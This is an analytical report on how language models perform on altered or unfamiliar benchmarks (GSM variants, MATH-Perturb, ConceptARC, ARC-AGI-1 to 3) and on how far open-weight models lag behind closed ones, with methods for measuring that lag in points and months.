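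The altered problems may also be slightly harder, since more of them have three-digit answers. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. Over a four-step solution, that difference would account for about two points of the model's eight-point drop.

Sampling noise can't explain the effect of the irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing the main models tested eight worked examples of the same problem without the clause did not restore their scores.

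People may also be misled by such clauses. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a pupil may feel obliged to use an extra one. Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could plausibly subtract the donated items. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that people rarely make mistakes in arithmetic this simple, but they didn't test anyone on the altered problems. Without a human score, the drops show that models are easily misled by a plausible distraction, but not that they are misled more easily than people.

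A further experiment added conditions that do affect the answer, such as a discount on a phone bill. With two extra conditions, Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview's stayed above 92%. These problems are meant to be harder, so the drop measures a limit on ability rather than brittleness.

### MATH-Perturb: small edits that defeat the old method

By 2025, the best models had nearly perfect scores on school arithmetic. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems, taking 279 from the highest difficulty level of MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little text as possible. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the original method, while in the hard version that method fails.

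One original problem puts ten people around a table and chooses three at random to give presentations. The chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. The second presenter has the middle seat in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

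| Model | Access | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Closed | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Closed | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Open-weight | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple edits barely affected the reasoning models at the top of the table. The other models lost five to seven points, but with 279 problems, a drop of that size in any one model could be due to chance. An earlier study, whose best model was GPT-4, reported that models lost 58% to 80% of their MATH scores when the numbers changed. The two studies used different models and problems, but Huang and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that newer models handle simple changes better.

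MetaMath-13B, an older open-weight model, shows clear signs of memorisation. The 279 problems came from both the training and test sets of MATH. After a simple edit to the problems, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on those from the training set, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set, which it had little chance to memorise.

Every model's score fell sharply on the hard edits, but these edits also break the rule of keeping the difficulty fixed. Huang and colleagues say that the edited problems require harder techniques, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes them as somewhat more complex. To separate the effect of memorisation from that of added difficulty, Huang's team read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes on problems where it had solved an easier version, and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods. If the same share held for all its errors on the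 hard set, memorisation would explain roughly nine points of its 16-point drop, but 20 mistakes are too few for a precise estimate.

Edits that turn a well-known problem into a different one can lower scores more, even when the new problem is easy. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced a Chinese-language benchmark of elementary problems with subtly shifted conditions, and reported performance losses of more than 50%. Warning the models in the prompt, or giving them examples, didn't solve the problem. Some of these errors may come from treating an odd detail in a famous riddle as a typo and answering the riddle the user seemed to mean. The paper acknowledges that a remedy shouldn't make models intolerant of real typos.

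### Testing for memory of coding problems

SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models fix reported faults in real software. The projects are public and widely used, so the reports, the code and the eventual fixes may all be in a model's training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a check that withholds information instead of altering it:

1. Experts divide the description of a fault into pieces, from general to specific.
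2. The model receives the task's identification code and a few general pieces. It can't see the project's files, the accepted fix or the tests.
3. The experts compare its answer with the hidden material and look for details of the task that the prompt hasn't yet revealed.
4. They then either reveal another piece or stop and request more concrete evidence of recall.

Difficulty hardly matters here, because even a very skilled model can't deduce an arbitrary detail that nobody has given it. The main risk is that a model very familiar with a popular project could guess the right function from a vague description, even if it had never seen that particular fault.

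The check can show that a model remembers a task, but not how much this raises its score. A model may remember a task that it could have solved anyway, as the strongest models in the GSM1k study probably did. Measuring the effect on the score would require new faults of matched difficulty, which are far harder to produce than arithmetic problems.

### ConceptARC: the right grid by the wrong rule

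All these experiments score only a model's final answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also judged the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 format. The puzzles are easier than most in the ARC sets, and each is about one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below.

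The researchers gave each puzzle to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as digits and once as an image. Each model had to return the output grid and a rule in plain English. Team members sorted the rules into three groups: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits all the demonstrations, and a rule that doesn't fit them. In a separate trial, pairs of judges working independently agreed on about 85% of the rules. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which participants saw images.

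In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour-code value, and remove the first two. That rule fits the demonstrations, but the codes are arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong grid on the test.

The model results in the table are for medium reasoning effort with access to Python. The last three columns break down the correct grids, and the figures for people exclude rules that the team couldn't classify.

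| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | Image | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Image | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Image | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
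| People | Image | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

With text input, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did. If a correct grid counts only when it comes with the intended rule, o3 scores about 55%. People score about 67%, assuming that their unclassified rules were like the classified ones.

When the puzzles are given as images, the scores understate how often the models work out the rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%, whether or not their grids were correct. These figures are well above each model's share of correct grids. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 scored only 5.6% when it could not use Python to analyse the image.

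Beger and colleagues found that the rule a model stated matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, though it may not be the rule the model followed. A fairer objection is that people never saw the digits, and might also have found numerical shortcuts if given rows of numbers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They argue only that a correct grid from text input isn't enough to show that a model has grasped the concept a person would use.

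### Newer models on altered grid puzzles

A shortcut that relies on the digits should fail if the digits disappear. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2 at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-1, its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. With 400 puzzles, a drop of 14 points is more than four standard errors. On ARC-AGI-2, the drops were 5.7 and 10.0 points, but with only 120 puzzles, the first could easily be due to chance and the second is borderline.

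The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the standard encoding by training on ARC puzzles, which would fit with Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of the ARC colour names. Alternatively, models may read any grid of digits more easily than a grid of punctuation, because tables of numbers are common in ordinary data and code. Making the same swap on a task unrelated to ARC would help to distinguish between these explanations.

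The drop in scores from changing the names and numbers in mathematics problems had almost disappeared for the best models by early 2025, but a new encoding for grid puzzles still lowered a later model's score by 14 points.

The most recent comparison, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), covers only open-weight models. The researchers wrote a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and reviewed 1,600 of them by hand. Eight models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ones. The 23-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of familiarity, because the researchers didn't test people on both sets to match their difficulty. At least one concept, counting, probably became harder, because the answer in the original puzzles is usually a simple separate bar, while the new ones require drawing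 the count over the input grid. The models also ranked in much the same order on both sets, as they would if the new puzzles were simply harder for all of them.

The new puzzles also allow a better-controlled test, because each has ten test grids instead of the usual one to three, and all ten follow the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. In about 70% of the puzzles, then, it solved some grids and failed others that follow the same rule. Faulty puzzles explain little of this, since in 69% of the puzzles every test grid was solved by at least one model.

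Some of these failures must be errors in execution, since Beger and colleagues found that even o3 struggled to reproduce complicated grids. But a model that had settled on a shortcut would also succeed on the grids where the shortcut works and fail on the rest. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so we can't tell from their results how often each kind of failure happened.

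## How far open-weight models have trailed on unfamiliar tests

Most of the open-weight models in the experiments with altered problems were small. ARC Prize's results of March 2026 cover the major Chinese open-weight models of the time. Blockchain.News' *ARC-AGI-2 Results* (2026) gives their scores on the semi-private set:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 12% | $0.28 |
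| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 5% | $0.17 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 5% | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4% | $0.12 |

All four scored below the leading closed models of July 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. By the time ARC Prize announced the results, the best closed model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had reached 84.6%, 73 points above Kimi K2.5.

ARC Prize published the scores on X, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, drew attention to them on 2 March. Blockchain.News links his post to the view that the results are evidence of the models' "relative fragility" on general tasks and OOD problems. It says ARC Prize holds a similar view, that the models are strong on narrow tasks and weaker at generalising. The article doesn't quote either post, so some of this wording may be Blockchain.News's own.

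The scores alone don't establish that the models are fragile. Kimi K2.5 solved about 14 of the 120 tasks, and the others solved five or six each, which is close to the level that Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. The article reports no scores on familiar tests for comparison, only that the models do well on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, so closed models had similarly low scores less than a year earlier.

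### The open-weight record on ARC-AGI-2

Open-weight models improved quickly after March. The table tracks the record among models whose status is reasonably clear. Dates and scores for models after Kimi K2.5 come from the ARC Prize results page.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 12% |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 60.4% |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% |
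| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.9% |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% |
| 5 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small (closed at launch) | 81.7% |

The jump between March and July is partly due to results missing from the official record. CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, although it averaged over tasks differently from ARC Prize.

ARC Prize's list doesn't mark which models are open-weight. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls Kimi K3 the best-performing open-weight model the foundation had tested by 31 July, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* treats V4 Flash 0731 as a released open-weight model. DeepSeek offers the parameters of V4.1 Flash 1017 for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence.

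It is less certain whether Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had open weights on 20 November. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says that the model would first be available with closed weights, and that the company planned to publish them a week later, once outside safety testing had finished. If it kept to that plan, the open-weight record on 20 November was 81.7%, and otherwise it was 78.1%. Despite its name, the model has 594 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion at a time.

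Two models from August could also change the table. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 65.8%, and Dots3-Note Preview, from Dots Studio, scored 76.8%. If Dots Studio released its model's parameters, open-weight models had already come close to their October record in August.

These scores depend heavily on reasoning effort. Kimi K3 scored 60.4% at its maximum setting, 55.0% at high and 12.4% at low. The low-effort score was no better than Kimi K2.5's in March, so on its own it could suggest that Moonshot AI had made no progress on unfamiliar puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), the DeepSeek model was much less sensitive to effort, scoring 61.4% at maximum and 46.0% at low.

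The March models may also have scored lower because they reasoned less. They cost less than 30 cents per task, whereas Kimi K3 cost $1.59 at maximum effort. But cost is a poor guide to how much different models reason, because DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 matched Kimi K3 at 4 cents per task.

Leaked puzzles probably don't explain Kimi K3's score. At maximum effort, it solved 68 of the 120 tasks (57%) in the public evaluation set, according to ARC Prize's task-by-task results. It scored slightly higher on the semi-private set, at 60.4%, so there is no sign that it memorised the published answers, though it may have trained on similar puzzles.

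The task list also shows roughly how much luck affects a single run. Kimi K3 solved ten public tasks at high effort that it failed at maximum effort. With that much variation, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731's one-point lead over Kimi K3 is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

### Open and closed models with the same ARC-AGI-1 score

A rough check of effective robustness is to compare open-weight and closed models that have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, the older and more familiar of the two puzzle sets. If open-weight models were unusually brittle, they should score lower than the closed models on ARC-AGI-2.

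Some open-weight models that matched a closed model on ARC-AGI-1 also scored close to it on the newer ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and the closed Claude Haiku 5.5 both scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, and scored 61.4% and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Inkling 2 Small and the closed Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 both scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Kimi K3 scored almost 18 points lower than DeepSeek on ARC-AGI-2. Both models are open-weight, so the difference must come from something other than open weights.

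This check covers only a small change, from one set of grid puzzles to a harder one, and a developer could have prepared a model for both. It also can't show how the models would compare if the familiar test were a science exam. On grid puzzles, though, the best open-weight models of late 2026 no longer stand out as brittle.

### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

The gap is large again on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The table lists scores for these and several other models from the ARC Prize results page.

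| Model | Access | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Open-weight | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Closed at launch | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 83.9% | 72.44% |
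| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5.6 | Closed | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Several closed models also do badly on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller and cheaper models, scored about the same as Inkling 2 Small, and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored slightly less than either. GPT-5.6 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score in the table but did worse on the games than Grok 4.7. A model can evidently be good at grid puzzles and poor at the games whether or not its weights are open. But some closed models score very high on the games, while no open-weight model on the list reached 6%.

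The scoring rule may widen the gap. A model that finishes every game but needs three times as many moves as people on every level scores only 11%. But ARC Prize stops a model after five times the usual human number of moves, so a model that completed every level would still score about 4% or more. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, so it must have failed many levels outright.

Some of the gap could also come from a difference in harness. The ARC Prize results page doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small used the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. The choice of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score at low reasoning effort by about 80 points, more than the gap between Sonnet and Inkling.

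Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days after Claude Sonnet 5.5, so ARC Prize may well have tested both in the same way. If it did, and if it used Anthropic's memory features, those features weren't enough to give Haiku, the weaker model, a high score. That would make it less likely that Inkling 2 Small's low score is mainly due to its harness. Running both models in the Standard harness would settle the question.

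Special software can help open models play the games. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs took first place in the competition's first milestone prize with a small open-source language model. The team's software turned the state of the game into Python variables, and the model reasoned, ran code and chose its next move. But only open-source solutions were eligible, so the win doesn't show that such a system could compete with the leading closed models.

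### The WeirdML timeline

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, so it provides only a few months of data on the gap. WeirdML provides a longer history. For *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Ihle ran all the major models he could find, going back to GPT-4, and recorded when open-weight models matched the scores that closed models had reached first.

GPT-4 set the first mark on WeirdML with its June 2023 version, the first that could handle the benchmark's long prompts. An open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, took more than a year to match it. The delay would be about three months longer if measured from GPT-4's original release in March 2023.

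On WeirdML, Anthropic's closed models Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved on GPT-4 in the first half of 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview did much better again in September. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open-weight reasoning model, followed four months later but didn't match the closed reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 raised the record for closed models in April 2025. An updated DeepSeek-R1 improved in May but still trailed o1. The Chinese models Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek but didn't surpass it.

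Eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models still hadn't caught up with that advance. Ihle concluded that the gap was not shrinking, but he called this tentative because he had so few cases. The first delay lasted more than a year and the second had lasted at least 11 months without ending, so it's also unclear from his data whether the gap was growing. His post predates the strong open-weight models of 2026.

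### How to measure a gap in months

In May 2026, Ihle and his collaborators extended this approach to 17 benchmarks, in the same study whose audit placed WeirdML among the cleanest. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually 5%, 10%, 15% and so on.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model that reached it and start a clock at that model's release.
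3. Stop the clock at the release of the first open-weight model to reach the same threshold.
4. Discard the result if the benchmark never tested an important model that would probably have got there first.
5. If the same two models define several thresholds on one benchmark, count them only once.

For a threshold $s$, the lag is

$$L(s)=t_{\text{open}}(s)-t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where $t_{\text{open}}(s)$ and $t_{\text{closed}}(s)$ are the two release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it was the first model to reach several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 reached some of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025. The difference is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

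A lag has a start date and an end date, so the researchers had to decide where to place it on a timeline. The forward-looking view places the 4.3-month lag at September 2024 and shows how long open-weight models would take to match the closed models of that time. The backward-looking view places it at January 2025 and shows how old the gaps were that DeepSeek-R1 closed.

The forward-looking answer, which people usually want, isn't available for recent models. Suppose a closed model released in January reaches 50%, 60% and 70% on some benchmark, and an open-weight model reaches 50% in April, but none has reached 60% by June. A forward-looking chart would show a three-month lag for January, because the longer lags at 60% and 70% haven't ended yet. The figure for January would grow as open-weight models reached those thresholds. The study uses the backward-looking view to avoid this bias. That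 view plots each lag on the day it ends, so earlier points don't change.

Because of that choice, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, appears on ARC-AGI-2 with a lag of about ten months, even though closed models first passed its score more recently than that. This puzzled one reader of the study. The lag is for a lower score threshold, which closed models passed in early 2025 and no open-weight model reached until Kimi K2.5.

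The same thing would happen with any open-weight model that improves on the open-weight record by a large margin. If ARC Prize had given DeepSeek V4 Pro an official score of about 40% in April 2026, closed models would have passed the highest thresholds it reached about five months earlier, and lower ones eight or nine months earlier. The average lag would be longer than the model's own lag behind closed models, because the method also counts the lower thresholds.

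### Private and public benchmarks

The study measured about 110 lags across eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both sets of benchmarks.

The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so their agreement makes the trend more credible. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result from July 2024 onwards. Before that, the best open-weight models included Meta's, and the Chinese ones were further behind.

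Open-weight developers may have trained to the public tests, which would explain the longer lag on private ones, but the study can't isolate that cause. It counts semi-private sets such as ARC-AGI-2 as private, and not all of its eight private benchmarks are unfamiliar tests. The eight include FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. These differ from the public benchmarks in subject and difficulty as well as in secrecy. Reasoning tests had the longest lag of any subject, but all three in the sample were private, so the effect of subject can't be separated from the effect of secrecy.

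Several problems with the data could make the private lag look too long:

- **Outside hosting.** To protect their questions, the people behind WeirdML, METR's tests and FrontierMath run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to keep any data. A faulty installation can lower a model's score without causing obvious errors, which would make open-weight models look worse on private tests in particular.
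- **Exposure on the closed side.** OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI-2 sends the puzzles to its developer's servers. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, they reached the thresholds too early.
- **Lucky scores.** The first model to reach a threshold is often one whose measured score is higher than its true ability, an effect known as the winner's curse. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed group more chances to be lucky.

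An invented example shows how the number of models matters. Suppose that every model's true score is 49% and that chance shifts measured scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each model then has a 31% chance of reaching the 50% threshold. With ten closed models, the probability that at least one gets there is

$$1-(1-0.31)^{10}\approx 0.98$$

while for three open-weight models it is only about 0.67. Closed models would tend to cross first even though all the models are equally good.

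The selection of data is another weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly all the code and initially judged which thresholds to accept. Ihle and his collaborators checked some results against the raw data and overruled the model in several cases, each time accepting a threshold it had rejected. They published the data, code and reasons for each choice, so others can test how much the selection matters.

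Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves, mostly on older public benchmarks. This could make the lag look larger or smaller than it was, depending on whether open-weight or closed developers chose more favourable test conditions. The more recent data are better, so the estimate for 2026 is more reliable than the long-term trend.

As far as one can tell from the study's data, none of these problems alone is large enough to account for a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests. Together, they make the exact size of the difference between private and public tests uncertain. The most direct remedy would be to run the same open-weight model on its developer's own service and on outside hosts, then compare the scores. The benchmark used for this could be public.

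### Furniture assembly

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a September 2026 report by Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham on the assembly of IKEA furniture. The benchmark tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones.

The seven-month lag is close to the private-benchmark lag in Ihle's study and longer than the four months Epoch AI finds on its composite index. This suggests that longer lags aren't limited to abstract puzzles. But the sample is small. If each photograph counts as one question, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. The best score rose by about 5 points a month on average, so an error of that size in one model's score could change the lag by about a month.

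At that average pace, a seven-month lag would correspond to a gap of about 36 points. Open-weight models might therefore seem to have failed the test if judged only by their scores, or to have nearly caught up if judged only by the lag.

### Points and months on the same test

The size of a gap in points depends on how fast the leading score is rising. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 a little over four months later, in November. The newer model leads by 3.3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 92.2 points on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 was already close to saturation, while scores on ARC-AGI-3's games rose from almost zero to the maximum in that time.

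The best open-weight score on the games by 20 November was 5.81%, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 in October. Closed models were then near 100%, over 90 points ahead. But GPT-5.6, the leading closed model when OpenAI released it in July, had scored only 7.78%, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% in the spring, as ARC Prize found. The threshold method can be applied to the dates on ARC Prize's results page:

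| Threshold on ARC-AGI-3 | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag by 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | GPT-5.6, 9 July | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 17 October | 3.3 months |
| 30% | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | None | At least 3.9 months |
| 60% | GPT-6, 2 September | None | At least 2.6 months |
| 95% | GPT-6, 2 September | None | At least 2.6 months |

Only the first lag has ended, and it is shorter than the typical lag on private benchmarks. It could be even shorter, because ARC Prize lists no score on the games for Kimi K3 and several other models that might have reached 5% before October. Whether a model reaches 95% depends on the harness, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard one.

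The 3.3-month lag at the 5% threshold is very weak evidence about the lag at higher thresholds. A model can reach 5% by doing about as well as people on the first level of each game, but to reach 95% it must finish nearly all the games efficiently. Closed models went from 5% to 95% in less than two months, between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but open-weight developers may take much longer.

Which test has the larger gap can depend on whether the gap is measured in points or months. Inkling 2 Small trails the best closed model by 14 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 97 on ARC-AGI-3, but in months it trails further on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Deep Think had already passed Inkling 2 Small's ARC-AGI-2 score of 81.7% in February, almost nine months earlier. The first listed closed model to pass Inkling 2 Small's ARC-AGI-3 score of 2.55% was GPT-5.6, less than four months earlier.

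On ARC-AGI-2, open-weight models narrowed the gap in points while falling further behind in time. In March, the best open-weight model scored 73 points below the best closed one, and by 17 October the gap was 17 points. But Kimi K3's July score came about five months after a closed model first reached that level, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017's October score came about eight months after.

This apparent slowdown comes partly from a burst of progress among closed models. Their record was just over 50% at the end of 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, so lags at the 60%, 70% and 80% thresholds are all measured from that month. If one open-weight model reached 60% in July and another reached 80% in October, their lags would be five and eight months, even though the open-weight record had risen by 20 points in three months.

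The difference in points is usually the better guide for choosing a model now, because a model that scores 5.81% can't play most of the games, even if closed models had the same trouble until recently. The lag in months is more useful for estimating when a capability will become freely available, provided the lag is measured at a score high enough to represent that capability. No open-weight model had reached such a score on ARC-AGI-3 by 20 November.

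## What an average of benchmarks hides

Claims that open-weight models have nearly caught up usually rest on an average over many benchmarks. That average can differ greatly from the results on any one test. CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows this, because the agency published the separate scores along with an overall rating.

### Nine tests and three averages

CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it didn't pick tests that would make DeepSeek look bad. The table gives the scores in percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the evaluation.

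| Test | Task | Held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | No | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | No | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | No | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | No | 96 | 95 | 96 |
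| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | No | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a software tool in another programming language | Yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | Yes | 46 | 63 | 79 |

CAISI describes only PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set as held out. Most of the other tests are public. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a borderline case because CAISI put the test together but took its 285 challenges from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University.

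Averaging the first six tests, the last three and all nine gives three different pictures:

| Tests averaged | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 87.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |
| Last three | 40.7 | 56.3 | 76.0 |
| All nine | 72.1 | 76.9 | 86.6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are level on the first six tests, but Claude leads by almost 16 points on the last three. The nine-test average gives Claude a lead of about five points, which doesn't match the gap in either group.

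Grouping tests after seeing the scores can exaggerate a contrast, but grouping them by whether they were held out gives much the same result. Claude leads by 16.5 points on the two held-out tests and by 1.4 points on the other seven. Secrecy can't fully explain the contrast, because Claude also leads by 14 points on the hacking challenges. DeepSeek's 32% on that test is less certain than its other scores, since CAISI used only some of the challenges and estimated the full score with a statistical model.

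An average also depends on how many tests of each kind go into it. Three of the nine are mathematics competitions, where DeepSeek does best. If CAISI's five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) count equally, DeepSeek averages 63.1 and Claude 70.7, and the gap grows from 4.8 points to 7.7.

The choice of tests matters even more. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own report shows its model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. But on CAISI's tests, it performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

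### Compression near the ceiling

A score can't go above 100%, so models that differ a lot in ability can have almost the same score on an easy test. CAISI's overall ratings give Claude Opus 4.6 about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If DeepSeek scores 46% on a test, tripling its odds gives 72%, a gain of 26 points. If it scores 96%, tripling its odds gives 98.6%, a gain of less than three points.

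GPT-5.5 shows the same compression on a larger scale. CAISI rates it 460 points above DeepSeek, which corresponds to more than 12 times the odds. It leads DeepSeek by 35 points on the last three tests but by only four on the first six.

By November 2026, ten models on ARC Prize's results page had the same ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, they ranged from 89.2% to 95.8%. Seven of them had ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ranged from 35% to 100%, although differences in harness may account for some of that spread. Including ARC-AGI-1 in an average of each model's scores would shrink the differences between these models without adding any information.

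A small gap between scores near 100% can still reflect a real difference. On OTIS-AIME-2025, DeepSeek failed 3% of the problems and Claude failed 8%, so DeepSeek's odds of success were 2.8 times Claude's. That ratio is larger than Claude's twofold advantage on ARC-AGI-2, but the models missed so few problems that one or two more mistakes by DeepSeek would change it a great deal.

### Strengths that cancel weaknesses

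DeepSeek led on four of the first six tests, by a total of ten points, and Claude led on the other two, by a total of six. The near-tie on the six-test average comes partly from these opposite leads cancelling out. Compression alone would have given Claude a small lead on all six tests.

Something similar happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that rates AI models, combined nine evaluations into an index and judged Kimi K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On grid puzzles, however, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 have different strengths. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI*, a page that collects published scores, lists these results:

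| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 60.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.0% | 72.1% | 80.1% |

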